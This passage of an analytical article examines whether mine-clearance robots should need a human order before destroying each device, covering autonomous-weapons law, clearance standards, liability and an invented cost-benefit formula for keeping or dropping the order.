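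At the speed in Clark's war game, one sonar searches about six square kilometres an hour. The American, Italian and Ukrainian researchers' land robot takes almost two minutes to search a square metre, so the sonar is about 200,000 times as fast. Sea mines are large, and many lie on the seabed or float above it, whereas a small plastic mine under a wheel rut gives any sensor very little to detect.

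Suspicious objects are also much sparser at sea than on land. The Navy's drones reported a few hundred in an entire shipping lane, while the metal detector in the invented field gave 510 signals in a single hectare. A supervisor on land would have to make more decisions in one field than the Americans apparently made in the strait in four and a half months. The ease of giving an order for each sea mine therefore doesn't show that a supervisor could give one for each signal on land.

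There are also fewer bystanders at sea than on land, and they are easier to see. A tanker shows up on radar from many kilometres away, and at 12 knots it approaches at about a third of the speed of cars on a road beside a land mine. No one is sheltering out of sight in a cellar, as people on land may be. The people most at risk are usually the team's own divers, and the supervisor knows where they are supposed to be.

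A navy can also leave mines outside the lane, because ships can keep to a marked route for decades, whereas a farmer needs the whole field cleared. Scott Savitz, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Fortune that a navy doesn't have to remove every mine, and that some waters have remained uncleared since the world wars.

Some of these advantages would disappear in a harbour, where chains, tyres and dumped machinery litter the bottom and people live and work along the quay.

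## What the law and clearance standards require

No mine treaty requires a person to order the neutralisation of each device, and states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Under the mine treaties, the US Navy could have let a drone blow up mines in the Strait of Hormuz without a human order, provided the Navy took the precautions to protect civilians that the law of war requires. Humanitarian clearance teams have less freedom, because their standards reserve the disposal of explosives for qualified people.

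The dispute over autonomous weapons matters for clearance because a robot that finds a mine and blows it up without a human order goes through the same steps as a weapon that picks its own targets. If the robot counts as an autonomous weapon, any future ban or control may apply to it.

### Whether a mine can be a target

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the treaty's existing protocols cover mines, among other weapons, and whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, regardless of its appearance.

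On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts working under the Convention adopted a report with a working description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the description, quoted in legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), such a system consists of one or more weapons and "technological components operating together". It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The text is not binding (Reuters, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

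The description does not limit targets to people, but most clearance machines still fall outside it. A robot that only searches has no weapon, a flail on a programmed path doesn't identify or select anything, and a robot that waits for an execution order depends on human intervention.

A robot that detects a mine and fires its own charge is harder to exclude from the description, because a charge that can destroy a mine can also kill a person, even though destroying a mine normally kills nobody. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said before the adoption that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing. The experts had considered but not adopted tests based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude a robot just by calling it a clearance tool.

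The best counterargument is that the Convention deals with weapons of war, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines an attack as violence against the adversary. A charity that blows up an abandoned mine in a farmer's field isn't attacking anyone. This argument is convincing for humanitarian clearance but weaker for a breach under fire, where the mines are part of the enemy's defence.

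The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, which the personnel have determined themselves, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The description covers a system that chooses within a class, which implies that it does not cover one limited to a specific group. At the roadside, six mines that a supervisor has approved in a batch would be a specific group. "Any anti-vehicle mine in this field until noon" is a class, so a robot under that standing order would still be choosing its own targets.

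Even if the work is split between a drone that finds the mines and a ground robot that destroys them, the pair can be a combination "operating together". Sari thinks this wording could also include equipment linked much more loosely to the weapon, merely because it can contribute data, although the chair said the meaning had not changed from earlier drafts. On Sari's reading, an army might have to put an unarmed survey drone through the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires for new weapons.

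### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Sari (2026), in a working paper on target selection, cites the version of 25 January 2023. The directive, as published with commentary by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, applies to the "design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding, and employment of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". It also covers the use of "lethal or non-lethal" force.

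Tech4Humanity Lab's *Automating Death* (2025) quotes the definition of an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The directive defines an operator as a person, as Sari notes, so intervention by a program at the control station doesn't count.

Here too, a mine could be a target, but it is harder to say which robots count as a "weapon system". The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover robots that only search. It also excludes mines and unexploded ordnance, but that exclusion concerns mines used as weapons and doesn't mention the machines that clear them. It is therefore up to the department to decide whether a robot with a demolition charge is a weapon system or an engineer's tool.

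| Machine | UN description | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that only searches | Outside, because it has no weapon | Outside, because it is unarmed |
| Flail on a programmed path | Outside, because it selects no target | Probably outside, for the same reason |
| Robot that needs an execution order | Outside, because a person intervenes | Covered as semi-autonomous if it counts as a weapon system |
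| Robot with a standing order or a veto window | Possibly inside | Covered as autonomous if it counts as a weapon system |

Even where the directive applies, it doesn't require an execution order. Rabechault and Zamora's *'A moral red line'?* gives the American formula as "appropriate levels of human judgement", and a commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing the field, the hours and the type of mine. The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, not police forces, clearance charities or other countries' armies.

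Rabechault and Zamora also quote Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, who calls the anti-personnel mine an autonomous weapon because it explodes when someone steps on it. In that sense, a robot that destroys mines without a human order would also be an autonomous weapon.

### The review conference of November 2026

At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, the Convention's parties gave a group of experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reports. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had asked for negotiations on a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The Convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal.

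Support is broader outside that forum. According to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea), and nine abstained.

The Geneva decision creates no new restrictions, and existing humanitarian law continues to apply, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) explains. For now, the decision doesn't require an army to withdraw a clearance robot or a charity to put a person between detection and neutralisation.

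The instrument due by 2028 could affect clearance robots, especially if it reuses the September description. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mentioned the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye's delegate said that the September description, too, leaves room for future understandings. States that use clearance robots could therefore propose an exemption, but it would have to rest on something other than the robot's purpose if the experts keep their September approach.

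Even a binding instrument might not require an order for each mine. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the September text affirms the need for human control and judgement. But Türkiye said for the record that this doesn't mean constant direct control, and that functions may run autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand. A standing order would satisfy that reading. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.

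### When the charge kills a bystander

Suppose a clearance robot detonates a mine beside a footpath and kills a walker. If a supervisor ordered it to neutralise the mine, the robot was not acting as an autonomous weapon under the UN description. Investigators would ask what the supervisor knew about the path and whether anyone had closed it.

The description doesn't specify whose life has to be lost, so a robot that fired by itself and killed a walker could meet it, even if its operators argued that the mine was the target and the death was an accident. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software then apparently selected the target, which investigators believe was a group of propane tanks. It would be odd to deny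 that the drone was a lethal weapon because it had aimed at a gas tank.

The Russian drone was sent to do damage, and the clearance robot to prevent it. This is a good moral distinction and probably a good legal one under the law of attacks. It helps less under the September description, which the experts based on capability rather than purpose. The walker's death doesn't change the robot's classification either, because the robot was just as capable of killing someone the day before.

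### When the charge could be turned on people

In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a bomb-disposal robot. They used the robot as a weapon, but it was not autonomous, because people operated it remotely and chose the target and the moment of detonation.

A robot that neutralises mines by itself could be easier to misuse. To keep its danger area clear, it needs software that recognises people, and that software could also help it find them. Turning the robot into a weapon against people might then take new programming but little new hardware. The chair's statement doesn't settle whether "capable" refers to the machine as its owner has set it up or as someone could modify it.

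The narrower meaning is more workable, because if every possible modification counted, almost any vehicle that can carry a charge would be an autonomous weapon, including many ordinary bomb-disposal robots. But under the narrower meaning, the owner would have to show that nobody can easily change the setup. A firing circuit that the navigation software can't reach would be good evidence of this.

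### Treaty duties to clear

The mine treaties require states to get rid of explosive devices but mostly let states choose how. Under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, each member has ten years to destroy all anti-personnel mines in mined areas under its jurisdiction or control, or to ensure that someone else does, though it can apply for extensions. Until then, it must mark and monitor the areas and keep civilians out. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

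The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets the same basic period for clearing leftover submunitions. It also requires its members to take the International Mine Action Standards into account, which gives those standards some weight in treaty law.

Neither treaty covers the anti-vehicle mine under the farmer's track. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons does, and it requires clearance without delay once active hostilities have ended. Responsibility lies mainly with whoever controls the ground. A state that laid mines in an area it no longer controls must offer help, to the extent that the party in control permits. The convention's Protocol V sets similar duties for unexploded munitions.

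Anti-ship mines are covered by a much older treaty, Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which requires warring states to do their utmost to remove their mines when the war is over. It was written for contact mines, although lawyers often apply its principles to newer types. During the war, the Americans cleared mines in Hormuz that they said Iran had laid. The treaty would not have required anyone to start that early.

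A state can meet these duties with deminers, contractors or machines. The Mine Ban Convention lets members keep the minimum number of live anti-personnel mines needed to develop and teach detection and clearance techniques. Researchers who have tested their software only on replicas could therefore ask a member state to let them test it on live mines.

### The International Mine Action Standards

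The United Nations issues the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) for humanitarian clearance. They aren't law in themselves, but they become binding when a country adopts them as national standards, as Lebanon has done with its own version, or when a donor writes them into a contract. In the standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

Under IMAS 09.10, the standard on clearance requirements, land counts as cleared when the organisation has removed or destroyed all explosive hazards in the specified area to the specified depth. Neither a tiller that neutralises 98 per cent of the mines nor a metal detector that finds 95 per cent meets this requirement by itself.

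Since nobody can prove that a field is free of mines, the standards also regulate how the work is done. The national authority accredits an organisation and its methods before they are used, monitors the teams, and may have a sample of the ground searched again. IMAS 07.11, on releasing land, adds the principle of "all reasonable effort". An organisation has made that effort when further work would take unreasonable resources for the little it would add, so it can comply fully and still leave a mine behind.

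IMAS 09.50, the standard on mechanical demining, treats a flail or tiller as part of a larger process in which the organisation tests the machine and decides what search has to follow. It also allows for remote operation. Lebanon's version is stricter about the follow-up search.

The disposal standard, IMAS 09.30, sets out what technicians may do at each qualification level. Level 1 technicians may destroy single items where they lie, but only types covered by their training. Level 2 technicians may also move items and destroy several at once, and level 3 technicians may also make many types of munition safe by other means. Improvised bombs require separate training.

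These rules come close to requiring a qualified person's approval for each demolition, but they don't describe an execution order. They regulate who does the work, on the assumption that the same person decides to fire. A robot can't hold a qualification, so a strict national authority would insist on a qualified person for every device. An organisation might reply that its level 3 technician had done the disposal by writing the standing order. The authority would have the better argument, because a technician's permission depends on the type of item, and nobody knows when the order is written what types the robot will find.

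In the mid-2020s, neither the mechanical nor the disposal standard had rules specifically for AI-based detection or for machines that fire by themselves. The UN and its partners revise the standards regularly, so this may change. An organisation still needs accreditation for a new method and has to show that it works. A national authority that wants an execution order for each device can make it a condition of accreditation without waiting for the international standards to change.

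Armies opening a lane in combat don't follow these standards. Their own rules, such as the British code for work with explosives, can be more explicit about the order to fire.

### Who answers for the damage

A machine can't be held legally responsible. The experts' December 2025 draft stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Which person or body is held responsible depends on national law and what went wrong.

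If a farmer drives onto a certified field and hits a mine that a robot missed, the explosion alone doesn't prove that anyone was at fault, because even a detector that works as specified misses some mines. Investigators would compare the robot's record with the accredited procedure. If the team followed the procedure, IMAS 07.11 favours passing liability to the state once the authority has accepted the land. If the operator skipped a strip, or the organisation installed a retrained detector without testing it on local ground, the organisation would normally have to pay. Courts usually hold employers liable for their workers' mistakes, and the operator might face charges for serious negligence.

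After a wrongful blast, investigators would start with the last person who could have prevented it. A supervisor who gave the order to fire before the sentries had reported the road clear would have a lot to explain. If the robot fired under a standing order, investigators would question whoever wrote the order, chose the boundaries and accepted the robot's error rate. Several people may then share the blame, making it harder to prove what each should have foreseen.

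In war, a military commander must take feasible precautions to protect civilians. A fatal mistake during clearance would rarely be a war crime, because those crimes generally require intent or knowledge, but military discipline and ordinary criminal law may still apply. A commander who kept using a robot after learning that it had fired with people nearby would be in a much worse legal position than one surprised by a first failure.

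Manufacturers are liable mainly for defects. The European Union's new product liability directive expressly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. A detector accurately advertised as having a 95 per cent probability of detection isn't defective merely because it misses one mine in twenty. Much of the world's mined land is also outside the EU. In the United States, a manufacturer can often avoid liability for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, if the product matched the design and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about.

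The state keeps its treaty duty to clear the land even if it hires others to do the work. Under international law, it is also responsible for the actions of its armed forces and of contractors who act on its instructions. That would include the private companies that the US military reportedly hired in Hormuz, if it instructed them in this way. This may be of little use to a fisherman injured by one of their explosions, because individuals usually can't bring such a claim themselves and foreign states often have immunity in national courts.

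The farmer could also receive no compensation if national law requires proof of fault and everyone did their job properly. A country can prevent this by setting up a compensation fund or by requiring clearance organisations to carry insurance that pays without proof of fault.

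## Should the execution order stay? The argument premise by premise

No mine treaty requires an execution order for each device, so armies, national authorities and clearance organisations mostly have to decide for themselves whether to require one.

### Who wants what

To get people out of minefields, armies have so far mostly bought remote-controlled machines. The Danish army is replacing flails mounted on crewed vehicles with machines that soldiers drive from a distance, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret får fjernbetjente robotter til minerydning* (2026). Ukraine's Third Army Corps claims to have been the first unit to use such machines in an offensive. By the corps's own figures, reported in Censor.NET's *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining vehicles*, they cleared 30 kilometres of routes in one sector without a casualty among the engineers. The corps says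 they finished one very difficult section in two nights, which would have taken two companies a week by hand. It also says that robots remove about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in its area.

In the British Army's drone trial, software helped soldiers find and identify munitions, while the UK government expects bomb-disposal experts to dispose of them. Hamilton (2025) goes further in *How autonomous tech can make combat engineering safer*, arguing for remote-controlled and autonomous breaching vehicles because crewed ones are high-value targets. The article is a US Army captain's opinion, not US Army policy.

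Clearance organisations are short of people. James Cowan, chief executive of the HALO Trust, told a UN meeting in April 2026 that its workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months. He said a smaller, more skilled workforce could achieve more with better detectors and "semi-autonomous machines", according to UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026).

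HALO's remotely operated excavators keep deminers away from the mine, but they dig less precisely than a person unless the driver is very skilled. HALO therefore suggested automating particular stages of the digging, according to GICHD's *2nd Meeting of the Mine Action Innovation Technical Group* (2025). HALO considers this method unsuitable for anti-vehicle mines and other devices with a large charge. Automating stages of the digging does not require a machine to decide when to neutralise a device.

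Robot makers disagree about how much to leave to the machine. Minerva Humanoids says that an experienced specialist makes the decisions when Roger works, and that it does not aim to replace people entirely, Antipov reports. At a session of the UN meeting, Subsphere, which is developing a robotic excavator, criticised exaggerated marketing of AI for mine clearance and presented technology as a "consultant to human judgement". Paul Cronin of Molten Labs said that autonomous robots belong wherever work is dull, dirty or dangerous, and that humanitarian demining is all three, according to CSIRO's *Designing robots to detect and deactivate landmines*. That is a good reason to send a robot into a minefield, whether or not the robot needs a human order to neutralise a mine.

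Some researchers would automate the whole job. *Eliminating Hidden Killers* describes robots that would eventually carry out every stage of clearance, including burning or exploding the mine. Engineers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy propose a robot that handles and disposes of mines autonomously, using AI to work out how to grip them (*Autonomous mobile manipulation*). By contrast, in a defence robotics case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), people coordinate the mission's objectives. The hazards listed for that case include a lost communications link and the unsafe disabling of traps.

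The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon, those that target people and those whose behaviour is unpredictable, and to limit all others. It repeated this position after the November review conference, according to A News. The ICRC is concerned with weapons used in war, but its reasoning also helps to judge clearance robots.

Nobody appears to have argued publicly for removing the execution order from humanitarian clearance, though such an argument may exist somewhere less visible. Proposals for fully autonomous robots come closest, but someone who wants a robot to destroy mines may still want a person to approve it each time. The objections to the order are therefore ones a critic could make, and no named group is known to defend them all.

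The case for keeping the order has four premises:

- Machines misjudge devices and their surroundings often enough to matter.
- Nobody can undo a wrong neutralisation.
- A person catches errors that the machine misses.
- Somebody must answer for the act.

Requiring a human order makes people safer only if the machine makes mistakes, those mistakes do harm, and the person catches some of them. The need for someone to be accountable is a separate reason to require the order, and it would apply even if the machine never made a mistake.

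### Machines misjudge devices and their surroundings

Hand-held detectors can give as many as 80 false alarms for every device they find, according to GICHD's *Innovation Conference Report 2025* (2025). HALO told the conference that detectors that combine metal detection with radar can reduce this to 16 in some places, though results vary greatly. Even at 16 to one, only about 6 per cent of signals come from a device.

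But people make mistakes too, and software might avoid some of them. A deminer with a hand-held detector gets the same false alarms as a robot carrying the same sensor. However, most deminer accidents happen during digging, and HALO expects partly automated excavators to perform more consistently than ones that depend entirely on the driver's skill.

This objection is a good one when the question is whether an object is a device, and better sensors may strengthen it. In Angola, HALO tested a magnetic resonance detector that responds to a mine's explosive instead of its metal. It reliably detected plastic anti-personnel mines containing RDX, a common military explosive, at depths of up to 12 centimetres. If a robot carried a sensor like that, a supervisor looking at its signal might have little to add.

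The objection is weaker when applied to judging whether it is safe to fire. The trials described so far measured how well software finds mines, but not how often it declares an area empty while somebody is in it. Until someone measures this, there is no basis for assuming that software checks the area as well as a sentry does.

A supervisor can also make the process safer without being better than the machine, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose the robot's software and the sentries each overlook one person in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same person only once in 10,000 cases. If the sentries only watch the robot's video, the figure could stay close to one in a hundred.

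A fault in the software that recognises people could also affect every robot in the fleet at once, whereas a sentry who falls asleep endangers people on only one road.

### Nobody can undo a wrong neutralisation

An explosion that kills a cyclist or brings down the wall of a house cannot be undone. A critic would answer that neither can an explosion under a farmer's tractor, if the mine stayed in the ground because a person hesitated. Stacey Pizzino of the University of Queensland told the UN meeting that nearly four in ten people injured by explosive devices in poorer settings die of their injuries.

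The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones. Someone who refuses to let a robot destroy a mine therefore leaves an autonomous weapon active.

Delay also means lost food and income. A study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found that sunflower crops in two regions of Ukraine could repay the cost of clearing a field in as little as a year. The World Food Programme asked the UN meeting whether mine clearance is too slow, too safe or too expensive.

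Most of this harm, however, comes from mines that nobody has found. Once a robot has found and marked a mine, a team can usually fence it off and destroy it the next day, whereas it cannot undo a detonation.

The order also takes little time compared with the rest of the work. At two minutes each, approving the destruction of all 115,453 anti-personnel mines that deminers cleared in 2025 would have taken about 3,850 hours, or a year of full-time work for two people. If a person had also reviewed 80 false alarms for each mine, the total would have been about 312,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 156 people.

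Digging up the same signals would take far longer, between 2.3 and 4.7 million hours at GICHD's figure of 15 to 30 minutes per excavation. A faster way to dig would therefore save much more time than removing the order. One already exists. The air-jet robot from IOS can do in about five minutes what may take 45 with a shovel, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian.

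A critic has a better case where nobody can fence off the mine. The vibration of approaching footsteps sets off Russia's POM-3 mine, and deminers avoid some Ukrainian villages because of it. If people still live nearby, a robot that has found such a mine should not leave it there for a week. But an order over a working radio link takes minutes, so the danger is a reason to give the order quickly rather than to drop the requirement for one. The objection succeeds only where waiting a few minutes is deadly or where no order can get through.

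### A person catches errors that the machine misses

In remarks prepared for informal talks at the United Nations, Bode (2026) warns that the "simple presence" of a person does not guarantee human judgement or control. She gives the example of software that suggests targets to an operator who has the final say but may succumb to automation bias.

A supervisor with hundreds of signals to review before dark might approve all of them. The order would then take time without preventing anything. It could also do harm if the sentries or the engineers took less care because they believed somebody else was checking.

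Defenders of the order can reply that this is a reason to organise the review properly. A supervisor who has time, has information the robot's software lacked and can speak to the sentries is much more likely to notice a mistake. This reply is fair, but it makes the premise conditional, because an organisation can claim the benefit of the order only if it can provide those conditions.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often supervisors catch a wrong proposal to neutralise a device, so this is the weakest of the four premises. A clearance organisation could get a first estimate by putting test cases in the supervisors' queue. If they caught 15 of 30 wrong proposals, it could say with 95 per cent confidence that they catch between 31 and 69 per cent of such mistakes. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show whether supervisors were reviewing proposals or approving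 them without scrutiny.

### Somebody must answer for the act

Holding someone accountable does not obviously require a separate order for each device. A commander who issues a standing order can answer for everything the robot does under it. The ICRC similarly argues that a person always decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and that people remain accountable for whether the attack is lawful.

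But the ICRC says that whoever activates such a weapon must consider in advance every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and for as long as it is active, and must allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits. The requirement comes from the law on attacks in war, but it is also a sensible test for a standing order to clear a field.

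Suppose a commander permits a robot to destroy any anti-vehicle mine in a field between 8 a.m. and noon. In a fenced valley with no footpaths, the commander can consider all the possible explosions at once because nothing that matters will change before noon. If a path to the school runs along the field, the commander also has to know when the children walk home and whether lessons might end early.

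*Operationalising human control*, an article from the military website Grounded Curiosity, objects that autonomous weapons put more time and distance between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. In the field, the commander signed at 8:00 and the explosion killed a cyclist at 11:40. The commander is accountable for the boundaries and the hours, but nobody is accountable for checking the path before the robot fired.

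This may be enough for a court to decide who is liable, but it may not satisfy the cyclist's family. At the UN meeting, Libya's mine action centre raised concerns about how to bring AI into national standards while remaining accountable to communities. People who have to walk past a minefield can reasonably ask for the name of the person who checked that it was safe to fire.

Even so, the objection mostly succeeds. The premise shows that a named person should be responsible for every neutralisation, and a good standing order can achieve that. The premise supports a separate order for each device only where something important could change between the morning's permission and the explosion.

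### A mine is an object

A critic of the order can also argue that the strongest moral objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to mine clearance, because a robot that destroys a mine targets an object rather than a person. In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", by which they meant machines autonomously targeting people (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

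The ICRC itself treats objects differently from persons. Its *Autonomous weapons* recommends banning autonomous weapons that apply force directly to persons "as opposed to against objects". ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would still permit some autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and radars, because the status of such objects rarely changes. A civilian bus carrying soldiers, by contrast, may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

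This reasoning applies even better to a mine than to a tank, because a mine has no crew. Nobody loses the chance to surrender when a mine explodes in an empty field. The argument therefore succeeds in that case, and the only remaining question is whether the robot is reliable enough.

Suppose the mine lies ten metres from a house where a couple live with the husband's father, who can't leave his bed. The robot proposes to explode the mine where it lies. The target is still an object, and the explosion isn't meant to hurt anybody.

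But somebody has to decide how much danger the family should accept. The team could fire now and risk the wall, or wait a day for an ambulance to move the old man. It could also send a technician to lift the mine out, which would protect the house but endanger the technician. A better sensor can't settle which of these people should bear the risk. A supervisor can ask the family what they want, and may learn that the neighbours' children play behind the house.

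The ICRC's own limits support the same conclusion. Even against objects, it would restrict autonomous weapons through measures such as keeping them away from civilians and their property, and having a person who can intervene and switch them off. A robot working in the fenced field could meet those limits, but one working in the house can't. The objection to machines killing people on purpose doesn't apply when the target is an object, but the objection to machines putting people at risk without human approval still does.

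### A break-even rule

Whether an order is worth having depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the person notices, and what the delay costs. A simple comparison of average costs brings these together. It isn't an established standard in the trade. Keep the order where

**q · r · H > D + (1 − q) · f · M**

The letters stand for:

- **q**, the chance that the action the machine proposes is wrong
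- **r**, the chance that the person catches a wrong action
- **H**, the harm avoided by catching it
- **D**, the cost of waiting for the order
- **f**, the chance that the person refuses a correct action
- **M**, the cost of that refusal

Without an order, wrong actions cause an average loss of q · H. With an order, the person stops some of them, so the average loss falls to q · (1 − r) · H. The difference, q · r · H, is the left side of the rule. But the order also makes the team wait every time, a loss of D, and the person sometimes refuses a correct action, an average loss of (1 − q) · f · M.

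All the costs have to be in the same unit. The examples measure them in minutes of a clearance team's work and count a death as 1,000,000 minutes, about eight years of full-time work by the whole team. Anyone who finds this too low or too high can use another figure. Every value in the table is invented.

| | Farm field | Breach under fire, link jammed |
|---|---|---|
| q, proposed action is wrong | 0.002 | 0.05 |
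| r, person catches it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H, harm avoided | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| D, cost of waiting | 5 | 100,000 |
| f, person refuses a correct action | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| M, cost of that refusal | 60 | 50,000 |
| Benefit of the order, q · r · H | 100 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the order, D + (1 − q) · f · M | 8 | 102,375 |
| Result | Keep the order | Fire without it |

### The farm field

In the farm field, the robot proposes to destroy a mine where it lies. A proposal is wrong if the explosion would endanger a person or damage something valuable, and one proposal in 500 is wrong. The harm of 100,000 minutes is equivalent to a one in ten chance of a death. If the supervisor wrongly refuses a proposal, somebody has to spend an hour looking at the spot again.

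The order's benefits are about 12 times as large as its drawbacks. With the other inputs held fixed, the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits if the supervisor caught fewer than 4 per cent of the wrong proposals, if the robot were wrong less than once in 6,250 times, or if the team had to wait more than 97 minutes for each order. A supervisor who caught 15 out of 30 test cases would be far above the 4 per cent threshold, but one who approved everything would fall below it.

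The loss assigned to a refusal is the input most likely to undermine the result. An hour is realistic only if the spot stays marked until somebody has checked it. If the software deletes the signal and the farmer gets his land back with the mine still in it, a refusal could lead to a death. The result reverses once M exceeds about 1,900 minutes, equivalent to about a one in 500 chance of death. A live mine under a field in daily use could easily pose a greater risk than that. So an order that lets a supervisor remove a live mine from the map may be worse than no order.

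The calculation so far leaves out the time wasted on demolishing scrap, such as tin cans. In the invented field with ten mines, about 85 per cent of the signals still came from scrap after the radar recheck, and each needless demolition would waste about 25 minutes. A supervisor who saw only the robot's signal might recognise one piece of scrap in ten. Checking each signal would therefore save about two minutes on average but take more than five, so it wouldn't be worth doing just to avoid demolishing scrap.

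If the team first uncovers the object with an air jet, which takes another five minutes, and the supervisor then recognises nine pieces of scrap in ten, the time saved rises to about 19 minutes per signal and the time spent to between 10 and 11. The review is now worthwhile for the time it saves, even if nobody is ever in danger, because the supervisor has seen something that the detector couldn't measure.

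Near the occupied house, the order is worth much more. If the robot were wrong once in 50 times and each mistake killed one person, it would be worth waiting about 10,000 minutes, or four working weeks of the team's time, for a supervisor who caught half of the mistakes. That is much longer than a day's wait for an ambulance.

### The breach with a jammed link

In the breach, a robot carrying a charge has found an anti-vehicle mine in the lane, and an enemy jammer has cut its link. The engineers need ten minutes to restore contact. The column behind them is under fire, with a one per cent chance each minute that a soldier dies. The wait therefore means an expected loss of 100,000 minutes in the common unit.

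The robot is wrong once in 20 times, far more often than in the field, because smoke hides soldiers who may have left their vehicles. Even so, letting it fire without an order causes an average loss of only 10,000, the same as one more minute under fire. Requiring the order causes about 20 times as much loss as it prevents.

Even a supervisor who caught every mistake would raise the benefit to only 10,000, which wouldn't change the result. A shorter wait would. The order would be worth keeping if the link worked and the supervisor could answer within about 15 seconds. A fibre-optic cable could make that possible, because a jammer can't block it, as long as nothing cut the cable. The case against the order here therefore depends more on the jamming than on the breach itself.

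The harm avoided could also reverse the result, but only if each wrong explosion killed more than four people. That is conceivable if families are sheltering in a building beside the lane. The commander should then accept the halt or open the lane somewhere else.

The rule compares only two options, and a commander usually has more. Engineers can send a plough through the lane or fire a line charge along it. The commander can also give the robot a standing order before it enters the lane, valid there for a few minutes and for one kind of mine. The ICRC's demand to consider every possible strike in advance is much easier to meet for a short strip of ground that the commander's own soldiers have just left than for a farm field over a whole morning. With such an order, a person would still have made the decision, but without a final check before the charge goes off.
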